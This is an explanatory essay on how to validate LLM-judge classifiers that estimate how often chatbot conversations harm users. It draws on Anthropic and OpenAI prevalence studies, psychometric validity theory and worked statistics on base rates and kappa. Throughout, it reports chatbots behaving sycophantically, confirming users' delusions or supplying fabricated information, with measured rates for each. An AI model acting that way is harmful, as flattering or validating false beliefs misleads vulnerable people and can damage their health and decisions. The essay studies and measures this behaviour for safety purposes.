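# Validating classifiers of harmful AI conversations when the outcomes are not observed

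## What these classifiers label and why outcomes are missing

A conversation-level harm classifier takes the whole transcript of a conversation between a person and a chatbot and assigns it a category or severity score for signs of harm. The signs might be a delusion that the chatbot has endorsed, talk of suicide, or a growing inability to get through the day without the chatbot. The classifier is usually a large language model, called an LLM judge, prompted with written criteria to do work that human raters would otherwise do. AI companies run these judges on very large samples of conversations, partly because nobody could read so many and partly because the conversations are private. The companies use the results to estimate how common each kind of problem is and to get some idea of where safeguards are needed.

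A company whose judge labels a conversation "severe" usually never learns whether the user came to harm that evening, a year later or not at all. Validating a classifier means showing that its labels track what they name, and the obvious way to do that is to compare the labels with outcomes. Without outcomes, researchers have to rely on less direct evidence, such as agreement with human raters or users' self-reports.

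### A judge at work on 1.5 million conversations

A well-documented example is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers set out to measure what they call situational disempowerment in a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, over one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

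The judge rates a conversation's potential to cause each of these. A conversation has reality distortion potential when the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs. It has value judgment distortion potential when the user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, and action distortion potential when the user leaves it decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to an estranged parent.

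The pipeline first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to screen out conversations with almost no relevance to the question, such as technical ones. It also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think a model should empower such a user. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on the three kinds of distortion potential and on four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. When it rated distortion potential moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. Finally, the system wrote short descriptions of the behavior, grouped similar ones and summarized each group, so that the researchers could study patterns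 without reading individual conversations.

The ratings depend heavily on the written criteria. For reality distortion, "none" describes a chatbot that gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings, while "severe" describes one that confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. A single reply agreeing that a neighbor is spying through the television is rated moderate. Fifty messages of encouragement for a QAnon believer are rated severe. High stakes raise a rating, and a financial decision counts as high-stakes if it involves more than $10,000 or a fifth of the person's assets. Role-play does not count if the user knows it is role-play. These rules are reasonable, but other reasonable people would have written some of them differently, and each rule affects the final count.

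Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In its summary of the research, Anthropic gives the severe rates for value judgments and actions as roughly 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind, so counting them would make the reported problem more than twenty times as large. Rates also varied widely by topic, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software development.

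### OpenAI's estimates, and what gets counted

A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These categories overlap. ChatGPT had upwards of 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people.

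| Label | Share of conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% | not measured | not measured |
| Severe user vulnerability (Sharma and colleagues) | about 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | not given | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | not given | 0.15% | 0.05%, on a wider definition |
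| Heightened emotional attachment (OpenAI) | not given | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things. OpenAI's label describes the user's state, while Anthropic's mostly describes what the chatbot did. If a chatbot gently steers a delusional user toward a doctor, that user belongs in OpenAI's 0.07%, yet the conversation could be rated "none" for reality distortion potential. If a chatbot insists to a user in good mental health that a birth chart rules out a certain medication, the conversation would be rated as having reality distortion potential, but the user would not be counted in OpenAI's figure.

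The two figures also count different things. A label can apply to a message, a conversation, or a user over a period of time, and the rate for one doesn't determine the rate for another. Suppose every user has 20 conversations a week, and 0.076% of all conversations are severe. If the severe conversations are spread randomly across users, about 1.5% of users will have at least one in a given week. If they all come from a few people whose every conversation is severe, the share of users is 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation in isolation, so their data cannot show where the true share falls within that twentyfold range. OpenAI's user and message rates for suicide are also hard to compare, because the user rate covers explicit signs of planning or intent while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

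The choice of unit also determines which harms a judge can detect. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety in mental health, describes users who drift toward delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. It adds that users can lose sleep and withdraw from other people even when nobody has written anything overtly unsafe. A judge that sees one transcript at a time will miss much of this. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges a version of this problem, in which requests look harmless until someone connects them with an earlier conversation. It introduces "safety summaries", short notes that carry such context forward for a limited time.

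That update reports how the new models did on internal tests but gives no new prevalence figures. In a more recent study, Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 to examine how people seek personal guidance, and measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the company as reporting sycophantic behavior in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The subject is closely related to that of the earlier study, where sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism behind reality distortion potential. But the new rates cover only conversations that seek guidance and use a much lower threshold than "severe", so they do not update the 0.076% figure.

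### Rare harms and false alarms

All of these rates are small, and small rates cause a well-known problem for any test. Four terms are needed to state it:

- The base rate is how common the harmful pattern really is among all conversations.
- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly harmful conversations that the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged.
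- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged conversations that are truly harmful.

Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is truly harmful, and that a classifier has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Run it on a million conversations. Of the 100 harmful ones it flags 99. Of the 999,900 harmless ones it wrongly flags 1%, which is 9,999. That makes 10,098 flags, of which 99 are right, so the positive predictive value is just under 1%. In general:

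positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Improving sensitivity hardly helps, since the classifier already catches nearly all true cases. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.99% for even half of the flags to be correct. False positives also inflate the prevalence estimate, so a company that only counted flags would report a rate of about 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

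OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company says it must accept some false positives to get useful recall. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

A similar calculation applies to the Claude study. A rate of 0.076% is roughly 1,140 conversations, all drawn from the 110,233 that passed the screener. If the judge had a specificity of 99% on the screened conversations, wrongly calling 1% of them severe, it would have produced about 1,100 false flags, nearly the whole total. The judge may well be far better than that. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's in the researchers' own check, and most conversations are probably far from the line between moderate and severe. But it takes a lot of carefully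 checked conversations to tell a specificity of 99% from one of 99.9%.

### Potential harm and actual harm

Even a perfect flag would not mean that anyone had come to harm, because it would identify only harm potential, which is a feature of the conversation. Actualized harm is something that happened to a person, such as losing savings on a scheme that the chatbot had praised. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor, who has the potential to disempower a patient by controlling access to medication and much of what the patient understands about their own health. Whether the doctor actually does so depends on whether the treatment serves what the patient considers their own best interest.

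The researchers tried to detect actualized harm by having their judge search for markers such as a user reporting an action taken on a false belief, or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. The judge found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actualized action distortion in 0.018%, and no actualized value judgment distortion. The reality cases are equal to about a tenth of the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and the action cases to about a fiftieth of the 13,172 with moderate or severe potential for action distortion.

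Those fractions should not be used as the odds that potential turns into harm, because the markers come from the same transcript as the rating of potential, the same model finds them, and nobody checked with the user. Anthropic calls the markers "reasonable evidence (but not confirmation)" that people had acted on their conversations, which seems about right. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because so much harm would leave no marker. That is plausible, but it assumes that the judge raises few false alarms. At a rate of 0.018%, even a handful of false alarms per 10,000 conversations would outnumber the real cases.

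### Why nobody sees the outcome

Research outside the companies provides little of the missing outcome data. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026, npj Digital Medicine) searched five databases and kept 119 of 3,137 articles. Of the 29 on people using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested chatbots with set cases or benchmark questions, mostly messages that researchers had made up. Such tests can show that a chatbot gives bad replies, but not whether those replies hurt anyone, because no real user receives them. Six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis" were purely conceptual. The reviewers conclude that it remains unclear how often most of these harms occur and how they affect users. They also point out that OpenAI's figures come from the company's internal classifiers, which no outsider has verified. The review's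 raters agreed only moderately on which articles to include, mainly because it was unclear how much harm an article had to discuss to qualify.

Privacy is the most basic reason outcomes are missing. Sharma and colleagues write that privacy restrictions confined them to single transcripts, and their analysis tool, Clio, is built to keep raw conversations away from researchers. Anthropic also keeps Claude.ai conversations for only a limited period. Most users would presumably want these protections, but they prevented the researchers from linking a conversation to a later one or to a hospital record. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic has Claude answer a fixed list of questions from partner researchers about each conversation in a sample. This lets more people ask questions, but the answers still come from the transcript.

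Many users also never report what happened, since someone who follows a chatbot's advice and regrets it has no particular reason to reopen the conversation and say so. The company can't tell these users apart from those who stayed silent because everything went well. The most serious outcomes may be the least visible, because a person who has died or is in the hospital doesn't send a follow-up message.

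Other users do return but see nothing wrong. In the conversations with markers of actualized reality distortion, most users kept their distorted beliefs. This is expected, because people usually stop holding a belief once they recognize it as false. Sharma and colleagues compare the slower forms of harm to losing oneself in a relationship and noticing only years later. Asking users how things turned out would not reliably uncover such harm.

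The last difficulty is that a company's efforts to help users can change the outcomes. OpenAI has widened access to crisis hotlines and moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, and trained reviewers look at rare cases from teenagers' accounts under its parental controls. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 100 people who would otherwise attempt suicide, and a prompt to call a hotline stops 60 of them. A researcher who later obtained the outcomes would find 40 attempts and might conclude that the classifier was wrong more often than right. Withholding help to get cleaner data would be wrong, so anyone checking labels against outcomes needs to know which users received help. A company's list of safeguards doesn't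 provide that information, and safeguards can fail. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that the alerts to parents had not worked as intended.

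## What it means for a harm label to be valid

Psychologists have also had to validate tests without observed outcomes. A person's anxiety, for example, can't be observed directly, and no single event in their life shows conclusively how anxious they are. In the 1950s, psychologists began to work out what could count as evidence that a test measured such things. Their ideas apply fairly directly to a label such as "severe dependence".

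### When there is no good criterion

A criterion is an outside fact, such as a diagnosis or a hospital admission, against which researchers check a label. They are studying concurrent validity if they collect the criterion at about the same time as the label, and predictive validity if they collect it later. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked what to do when no available criterion is good enough. They used the word "construct" for an attribute that researchers postulate and expect to show up in test scores. Vulnerability and dependence on a chatbot are both constructs in this sense.

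Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if a psychologist says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, because ambitious students would sweat too. The psychologist then needs predictions on which the two explanations differ. If the test measures anxiety, patients with an anxiety diagnosis should score higher than other people, and high scorers should seem tense to their friends. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career aims. In the example, the predictions about anxiety hold and scores are almost unrelated to career aims, so the psychologist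 can be fairly confident that the test measures anxiety, even without a definitive measure of anxiety to check it against.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observable facts. For dependence, a researcher might predict that dependent users become distressed when the service is down, that they rarely take problems to friends, and that their dependence ratings fall when they find other support. None of these facts defines dependence, but repeated failures of such predictions would give researchers reason to doubt the label. A single failure is harder to interpret, because the fault could lie in the label, the other measure or the researcher's idea of dependence.

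The method also requires people to mean roughly the same thing by a word. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that supports a test for one will count against it for the other. People could disagree in the same way about dependence on a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues report the phrase "my brain cannot hold structure alone" from conversations with severe dependence. A clinician might take it as a sign that the person is losing the ability to cope, while someone with an attention disorder who uses the chatbot as a planner might think it describes a useful aid.

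Even when a criterion is available, it may be no better than the test it is used to check. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. They see no reason to trust that observation more than a drawing test meant to detect the same trait. A company has a similar problem when it checks its judge against psychiatrists reading transcripts, since neither the judge nor the psychiatrists have met the users.

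A rough criterion can be a useful start. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then turned out to be more consistent than touch. Samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and different observers got the same result. Eventually people trusted the thermometer over their hands. An LLM judge could in principle become more trusted than its human raters in the same way, but it would first need similar successes, and disagreeing with the raters does not count as one.

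*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned these ideas into a practical procedure. It requires convergent evidence, that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant evidence, that measures of different traits do not agree too much. Both are needed because every score reflects the method as well as the trait. For example, in 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which seemed implausibly high. A rater's general impression of a person had apparently influenced every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect.

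Campbell and Fiske found the same thing in a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. But the ratings of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The test was unreliable, which explains part of the gap. Even so, the children may mostly have been rating how much they liked one another.

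### Interpretations and uses

By the 1980s psychologists had several kinds of validity, and test developers could pick whichever was easiest to show. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* (Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues, 2021) describes how Samuel Messick unified them in 1989. Messick treated how well a test matches a criterion and how well it covers its content both as evidence of what the scores mean. He defined validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the "inferences and actions" that people base on scores, a definition that *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) quotes at length.

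On this view, calling a classifier valid makes little sense without saying what one wants to conclude from it or do with it. Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as part of validity, and these can affect what a score means. If users learn that talk of suicide triggers an alert, some will stop mentioning it, and a low rate of flags will then partly reflect how guarded users have become.

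Michael Kane, another validity theorist, turned this broad view into a procedure with two steps. Researchers first write down every inference that leads from a score to a decision, and then they look for evidence on each. As Hawkins and colleagues set it out, the chain for a theoretical construct has five inferences. For a rating of severe dependence they would be roughly these:

- **Scoring:** the judge applied the written criteria as the researchers intended.
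- **Generalization:** another run of the judge, or another similar sample of conversations, would give similar results.
- **Extrapolation:** the rating reflects the user's dependence and not just the wording of one transcript.
- **Theory-based interpretation:** the researchers' account of dependence explains why these users write as they do.
- **Implications:** the rating is a good enough basis for a particular decision, such as showing the user a reminder to take a break.

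One unsupported inference puts the whole argument in doubt. Sharma and colleagues' comparison of their judge with human labels bears on scoring, but it can't help much with extrapolation, because both the humans and the judge labeled conversations without examining users. Kane (2013) warns in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that evidence for an interpretation is not evidence for a use, so the last inference needs its own support. A failed use also doesn't show that the interpretation was wrong. If a company drops an alert because it frightens people, the ratings behind the alert may still have been accurate.

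### Whether the attribute has to exist

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that earlier accounts of validity had made a simple question complicated. They propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because mercury expands as it gets hotter. They treat the strength of the evidence for this causal link, and whether people use the thermometer well, as separate questions.

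The strongest argument for their position is that good evidence can mislead. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* uses the example of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. The chemists had good evidence for their interpretations, so Kane's definition seems to make their measurements of phlogiston valid, even though phlogiston doesn't exist. Similarly, clinicians, judges and users might all agree on who has a new syndrome of chatbot use, and it might still turn out to be three unrelated conditions.

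Kane had already answered an earlier version of this argument in a comment on an essay by Borsboom (2006). Kane accepts the causal reading as a common and reasonable one but denies that it is the only reading, or always the best. Larroulet Philippi makes a different point, that "cause" needs to be more exact. If a valid score must respond to every change in the attribute and to nothing else, then no intelligence test is valid, because mood and motivation affect the result. But if some causal link is enough, then a count of late-night messages is a valid measure of distress as long as distress disturbs sleep and poor sleep leads to late-night messages. Larroulet Philippi concludes that how tight the link must be depends on what the researcher wants to know, which makes purpose part of the definition again.

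*Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) presents a less strict version of the causal account, which requires a causal relationship of "sufficient strength". It also distinguishes a procedure's potential to measure something from the validity of the particular scores it produces. For example, a judge might be able to detect dependence in English but produce worthless ratings for conversations in a language it handles badly.

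I find that the causal test, whatever its standing as a definition, exposes a difference between two of Anthropic's labels.

Vulnerability fits the causal account well because a user's state affects what they write, which in turn affects the rating. Reality distortion potential fits less well because it concerns what a conversation could do to someone's beliefs, and a possible future effect can't cause a rating today. The text causes the rating, whether or not it later causes a false belief. Potential could be treated as a present property, like the fragility of a glass, but people know that glass is fragile because they have seen similar glasses break, and here the outcomes of similar conversations are not observed.

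### From a broad idea to a percentage

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate generative AI face the same measurement problems as social scientists and should borrow their methods. They adapt a four-level framework that helps show where a label's meaning can change between the idea and the published number.

| Level | What it is | For reality distortion potential |
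|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by a term | A chatbot leading someone to lose touch with what is true |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | A conversation that could leave the user with distorted beliefs, at four levels of severity |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures that produce the scores | The screening model, the written criteria and Claude Opus 4.5 as judge |
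| Measurements | The scores themselves | A rating for each conversation, and the severe rate of 0.076% |

Wallach and colleagues criticize machine learning researchers for often going straight from the background concept to an instrument. Sharma and colleagues instead defined disempowerment, distinguished it from related ideas such as losing a skill or deferring to an expert, and published their prompts, so readers can see where each step might go wrong.

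The definition is about the user's beliefs, but the severity levels are mostly about the chatbot's conduct. A chatbot that supplies fabricated information can earn a "severe" rating even if the user spots the error immediately. The same level also covers a chatbot that confirms a delusion. An invented court case and an assurance that the user is a prophet are both bad, but they call for different remedies, and a single severe rate can't tell a reader which of them is more common. (Sharma and colleagues do report this separately, and outright fabrication was rare.)

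The judge also has to decide which beliefs are false. Potential distortions were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, such as whether a boyfriend was a narcissist, and a transcript can't settle that. A woman who writes that her former partner is following her may be delusional or may be describing a crime. Unless the conversation contains other clues, a judge can only go by how plausible the story sounds and how emphatically the chatbot agrees with it, so its ratings could reflect plausibility and tone more than truth.

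Sharma and colleagues document a clear error of this kind in another label. Their "authority projection" scale was meant to identify users who treated the AI as an authority over them, but it also flagged users who did the opposite and had the AI call them "Master". These reversed cases were the second most common type in a breakdown of 539 conversations. The definition was sound, but the instrument apparently detected the language of hierarchy without distinguishing whether the user or the AI held the authority.

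A label's meaning can also change when people apply the measurements to conversations that nobody sampled. To give a sense of scale, Sharma and colleagues apply their rate to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and get about 76,000 severe cases daily. This estimate assumes that those conversations resemble one December week on Claude.ai, where about 40% of use was software development. A companion app would have a very different mix. The screening model also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any scale, so the published rates are based on an incomplete set.

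Wallach and colleagues suggest seven ways to examine a measure. Three are convergent, discriminant and predictive validity. The other four are whether the measure looks reasonable (face validity), whether it covers the important parts of the concept (content validity), whether it confirms things already known about the concept (hypothesis validity) and what effects the measuring has (consequential validity). They want people outside machine learning to help with the definitions, which doesn't require reading code. In their example, a measure of demeaning text, people with disabilities might point out that the researchers overlooked being called "inspirational". People who have recovered from psychosis could probably make similar corrections to a scale for reality distortion.

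### Three claims that a label might support

Much of the confusion about validity goes away once it is clear what a company is claiming about a label. It might claim that the label describes the transcript, predicts what will happen to the user, or justifies an action. Each claim needs its own evidence, because showing that one is true does not guarantee that another is.

An example of a descriptive claim is that the chatbot confirmed a delusion in this conversation. To support it, researchers need clear criteria that cover the right behavior. Careful readers who apply those criteria should reach the same answer as the judge, and the measure of agreement should correct for chance, as kappa does. Researchers also need to show that the judge isn't responding to something else, such as an emotional tone. This is by far the easiest claim to test because they don't need to know what happened to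 the user.

To claim that a label predicts harm, researchers need a criterion that doesn't come from the same transcript, such as an interview soon afterward, a later hospital admission, or a surrogate outcome (an earlier and easier measurement that stands in for the one that matters). They also need to compare labeled users with similar unlabeled ones. A label could pass this test while describing the transcript badly. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who tests whether workers can manipulate blocks only because the scores predict something else. Likewise, a judge might tend to rate very long conversations as severe. If people who sleep badly have longer conversations and are more likely to become ill, the label would predict illness without reliably describing the chatbot's replies.

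To justify an intervention, a company needs evidence that people do better when it acts on the label than when it doesn't. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 users with a severe label are admitted to a hospital within a year, compared with 10 of 10,000 similar users without one. The label predicts admission, since the rate is five times as high, but 99.5% of the labeled users are not admitted. Locking all their accounts or calling the police would be hard to defend. Showing them all a hotline number might be worthwhile, but that depends on whether the message helps, annoys people or drives them to a less careful chatbot. The most direct evidence would come from randomly choosing which labeled users see the message, if it is ethical to withhold it from the others.

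The word "potential" makes it easy to mistake a description for a prediction. Sharma and colleagues distinguish potential from actual harm, and their check against human raters supports a descriptive claim. But a reader told that a conversation has severe potential to distort someone's beliefs will reasonably take this as a statement about risk. The study does contain some evidence about risk, which is worth testing properly.

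### Does vulnerability really go with distortion?

Sharma and colleagues expected distortion potential to be more common among users who were vulnerable, dependent on the chatbot, attached to it or inclined to treat it as an authority ("authority projection"). The rate of moderate or severe potential rose steadily with vulnerability and dependence, and less regularly with attachment and authority projection. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual harm also became more common as each factor rose, especially authority projection and attachment. The researchers conclude that the factors can serve as indicators of elevated risk. Cronbach and Meehl recommended this kind of evidence, in which researchers predict how constructs should be related and the scores match the prediction.

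Claude Opus 4.5 rated both variables in the relationship from the same transcripts. If messages full of distress make a conversation seem worse in every respect, the model will give higher ratings on every scale, as Thorndike's raters apparently did. Rating each scale in a separate prompt would stop one rating from directly influencing another, but the model would still read the same distressed messages each time.

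Some of the scales also overlap by definition. A user who brings many problems to the AI meets part of the description of moderate dependence, and a user who outsources many decisions to it across different areas of life has severe action distortion potential, so those two ratings should rise together. Vulnerability is mostly about the user's circumstances and reality distortion potential is mostly about the chatbot's replies, so they overlap less and are a fairer pair to test.

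In a 1956 study of 166 people that Campbell and Fiske report, peers' ratings of intelligence and effort correlated at 0.66, while objective measures of the two correlated at only 0.10. Someone with only the ratings would have wrongly concluded that intelligent people try much harder. The intelligence ratings did correlate with measured intelligence, at 0.46, but they correlated just as strongly with measured effort.

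A similar study of chatbot conversations would measure each trait in two ways. The judge would rate both traits from the full transcript as usual. For a measure of vulnerability that doesn't depend on the transcript, users who agreed to take part could fill in a questionnaire about distress and social support before a conversation. For reality distortion potential, human fact-checkers could rate the chatbot's replies without seeing what the user wrote about their own state.

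The table gives invented correlations for such a study. The first number in each cell is the correlation expected if vulnerable users really have more distorting conversations, and the second is the correlation expected if the link comes entirely from the judge.

| | Vulnerability, by judge | Distortion, by judge | Vulnerability, by questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion, by judge | 0.35 or 0.35 | | |
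| Vulnerability, by questionnaire | 0.64 or 0.64 | 0.35 or 0.00 | |
| Distortion, by fact-checkers | 0.35 or 0.00 | 0.64 or 0.64 | 0.35 or 0.00 |

The top left cell corresponds to the evidence that Sharma and colleagues have, and it is the same under both explanations. So are the two cells with 0.64, where the judge agrees well with the outside measure of the same trait. A company could therefore show that its judge rates both vulnerability and distortion well, even if the relationship between them is spurious. The three remaining cells differ between the explanations because at least one rating in each comes from outside the judge. If those correlations were about 0.18, roughly half of the original link would be real.

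A noisy questionnaire could spoil this test by pulling its correlations toward zero, which would make a real link look like a product of the judge. The 0.64 cells are some evidence against this, since a noisy questionnaire would also agree poorly with the judge about vulnerability. Campbell and Fiske also recommend including traits that ought to be unrelated. For example, the judge might rate the grammar of the chatbot's replies. If its ratings were lower in conversations with distressed users and an ordinary grammar checker's were not, that would be good evidence of a halo effect.

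Sampling would be harder, because a random thousand conversations would contain about three with severe vulnerability and, on average, fewer than one with severe reality distortion potential. Using only conversations that had passed the screening model would hide some of any real link between the two traits. That model is meant to keep a conversation if *either* trait is present, so among the conversations it kept, those without vulnerability would be more likely to have distortion potential. Researchers would need to add screened conversations to a random sample and weight each group by its true share.

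Researchers could run a cheaper experiment without recruiting users, by rewriting the user's messages in existing conversations to remove signs of distress, leaving the chatbot's replies unchanged and having the judge rate the conversations again. If the distortion ratings fell, the user's distress must have been contributing to them. Whether that is a mistake depends on how distortion potential is defined, since the same flattery may well be more dangerous to someone in a crisis. But if vulnerability counts toward distortion potential, the vulnerability and distortion ratings will be correlated by construction, and that correlation can't be evidence that vulnerable users are at greater risk.

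## Agreement among human raters and with the classifier

The usual way to test whether a harm label describes the transcript correctly is to have people label some transcripts and count how often the classifier agrees with them. But high agreement can mean very little if chance alone would produce it, if the raters don't agree with one another, or if they read an unusual set of conversations.

### Correcting for chance

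Suppose that two people read the same 1,000 conversations and flag those in which the chatbot reinforced a delusion.

| | Second rater flags | Second rater doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 10 | 10 |
| First rater doesn't flag | 10 | 970 |

The two raters agree on 980 of the 1,000 conversations, or 98%, but the second rater flagged only half of those that the first rater flagged. Nearly all of the agreement is on conversations that neither rater flagged. Two people who each flagged 20 conversations at random would agree about 96% of the time.

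Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each rater flags 2% of conversations. By chance, both would flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of them and neither would flag 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so chance agreement is 0.9608. Observed agreement is 0.98, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, which is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

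Kappa also depends on how common the harm is. The next table assumes that each rater flags 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, and that the two raters make errors independently.

| Share of conversations truly harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.07 |

The raters are equally skilled in every row. In the last row, more than nine in ten of their flags are false alarms, and the two raters rarely raise one on the same conversation. In practice, both raters may misread the same misleading passage, which raises kappa without making either more accurate. Researchers usually, and sensibly, fill a validation set with harmful conversations because a random sample would contain hardly any, but a kappa of 0.80 on such a set doesn't mean that raters would reach 0.80 on ordinary traffic.

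Three related statistics handle ratings that are more complicated than yes or no:

- **Weighted kappa** is for ordered levels, such as none, mild, moderate and severe. It penalizes disagreements more when they are further apart. With linear weights, a disagreement between "none" and "severe" counts three times as much as one between "none" and "mild", and with quadratic weights it counts nine times as much.
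- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, even if some ratings are missing, and for categories, ranks or numbers.
- **The intraclass correlation**, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences among the conversations and not from the raters or from noise. Some versions count it as disagreement if one rater is harsher than another across the board. The version known as ICC(3,1) normally doesn't, so a judge that scored every conversation exactly two points above a psychiatrist would still get a perfect 1.

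### One labeler and 50 conversations

Sharma and colleagues validated their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 conversations. One human labeler rated each conversation on the three kinds of distortion potential and the four amplifying factors, which made 350 ratings. The judge gave the same rating as the labeler in 260 cases (74.29%) and came within one severity level in 337 (96.29%). The other 13 ratings were two or three levels off.

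The other candidate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the labeler slightly more often, at 75.71%. But it was two or three levels off on 34 ratings, so the researchers chose Opus. Weighted kappa also penalizes large errors more heavily, so a few of them can lower it more than many small ones.

The "within one level" figure is lenient because the scale has only four levels. If the true levels were evenly spread, a judge that picked levels at random would be within one level 62.5% of the time, and a judge that called everything "moderate" would be within one level 75% of the time. The figure also counts severe conversations rated moderate as successes, and these errors matter most for the published severe rates. In the main sample, Opus rated about 6,100 conversations moderate for reality distortion potential and about 1,100 severe. If a careful reader would have rated a tenth of the moderate ones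 severe, correcting those ratings would raise the severe rate by more than half.

The exact-match figure is stricter, but it is hard to interpret with only one labeler. If a second person had rated the same conversations and matched the first on 75% of ratings, the judge would be about as good as another person, but if the two had matched on 95%, the judge would be much worse. Some of the 90 mismatches could also be the labeler's mistakes, or conversations where the right rating is unclear.

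The 50 conversations were not typical either. Sharma and colleagues drew them from English conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The screening model let through 21.6% of a sample of user-rated conversations, compared with 7.35% of ordinary traffic. The researchers then used early versions of their classifiers to find conversations at each level of severity, oversampling severe ones. But severe conversations that the early classifiers missed were less likely to be picked, so the test provides little evidence of how many harmful conversations the judge misses.

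Fifty conversations are also too few to estimate a low false-alarm rate precisely. Even if none of them had been severe and Opus had never called one severe, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly have been as high as 6%. A rate of 1% would account for nearly all the published cases of severe reality distortion potential.

The researchers had even less evidence of the judge's accuracy on actualized harm. They adjusted its prompts until its output matched their own view of a handful of positive examples, so agreement on those examples can't count as a test. They argue that a judge prone to false positives would have wrongly flagged many conversations when they scanned the larger dataset from which the examples came. That is a fair argument against frequent false positives. But actualized action distortion appeared in fewer than 2 in 10,000 conversations, and to notice a false-positive rate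 that low, they would have needed to scan tens of thousands of conversations and check the ones the judge flagged.

The researchers could not find any positive examples of actualized value judgment distortion to tune the judge on. The judge later found no cases in 1.5 million conversations. This may be because such harm leaves few traces in transcripts, or because the judge could not recognize it.

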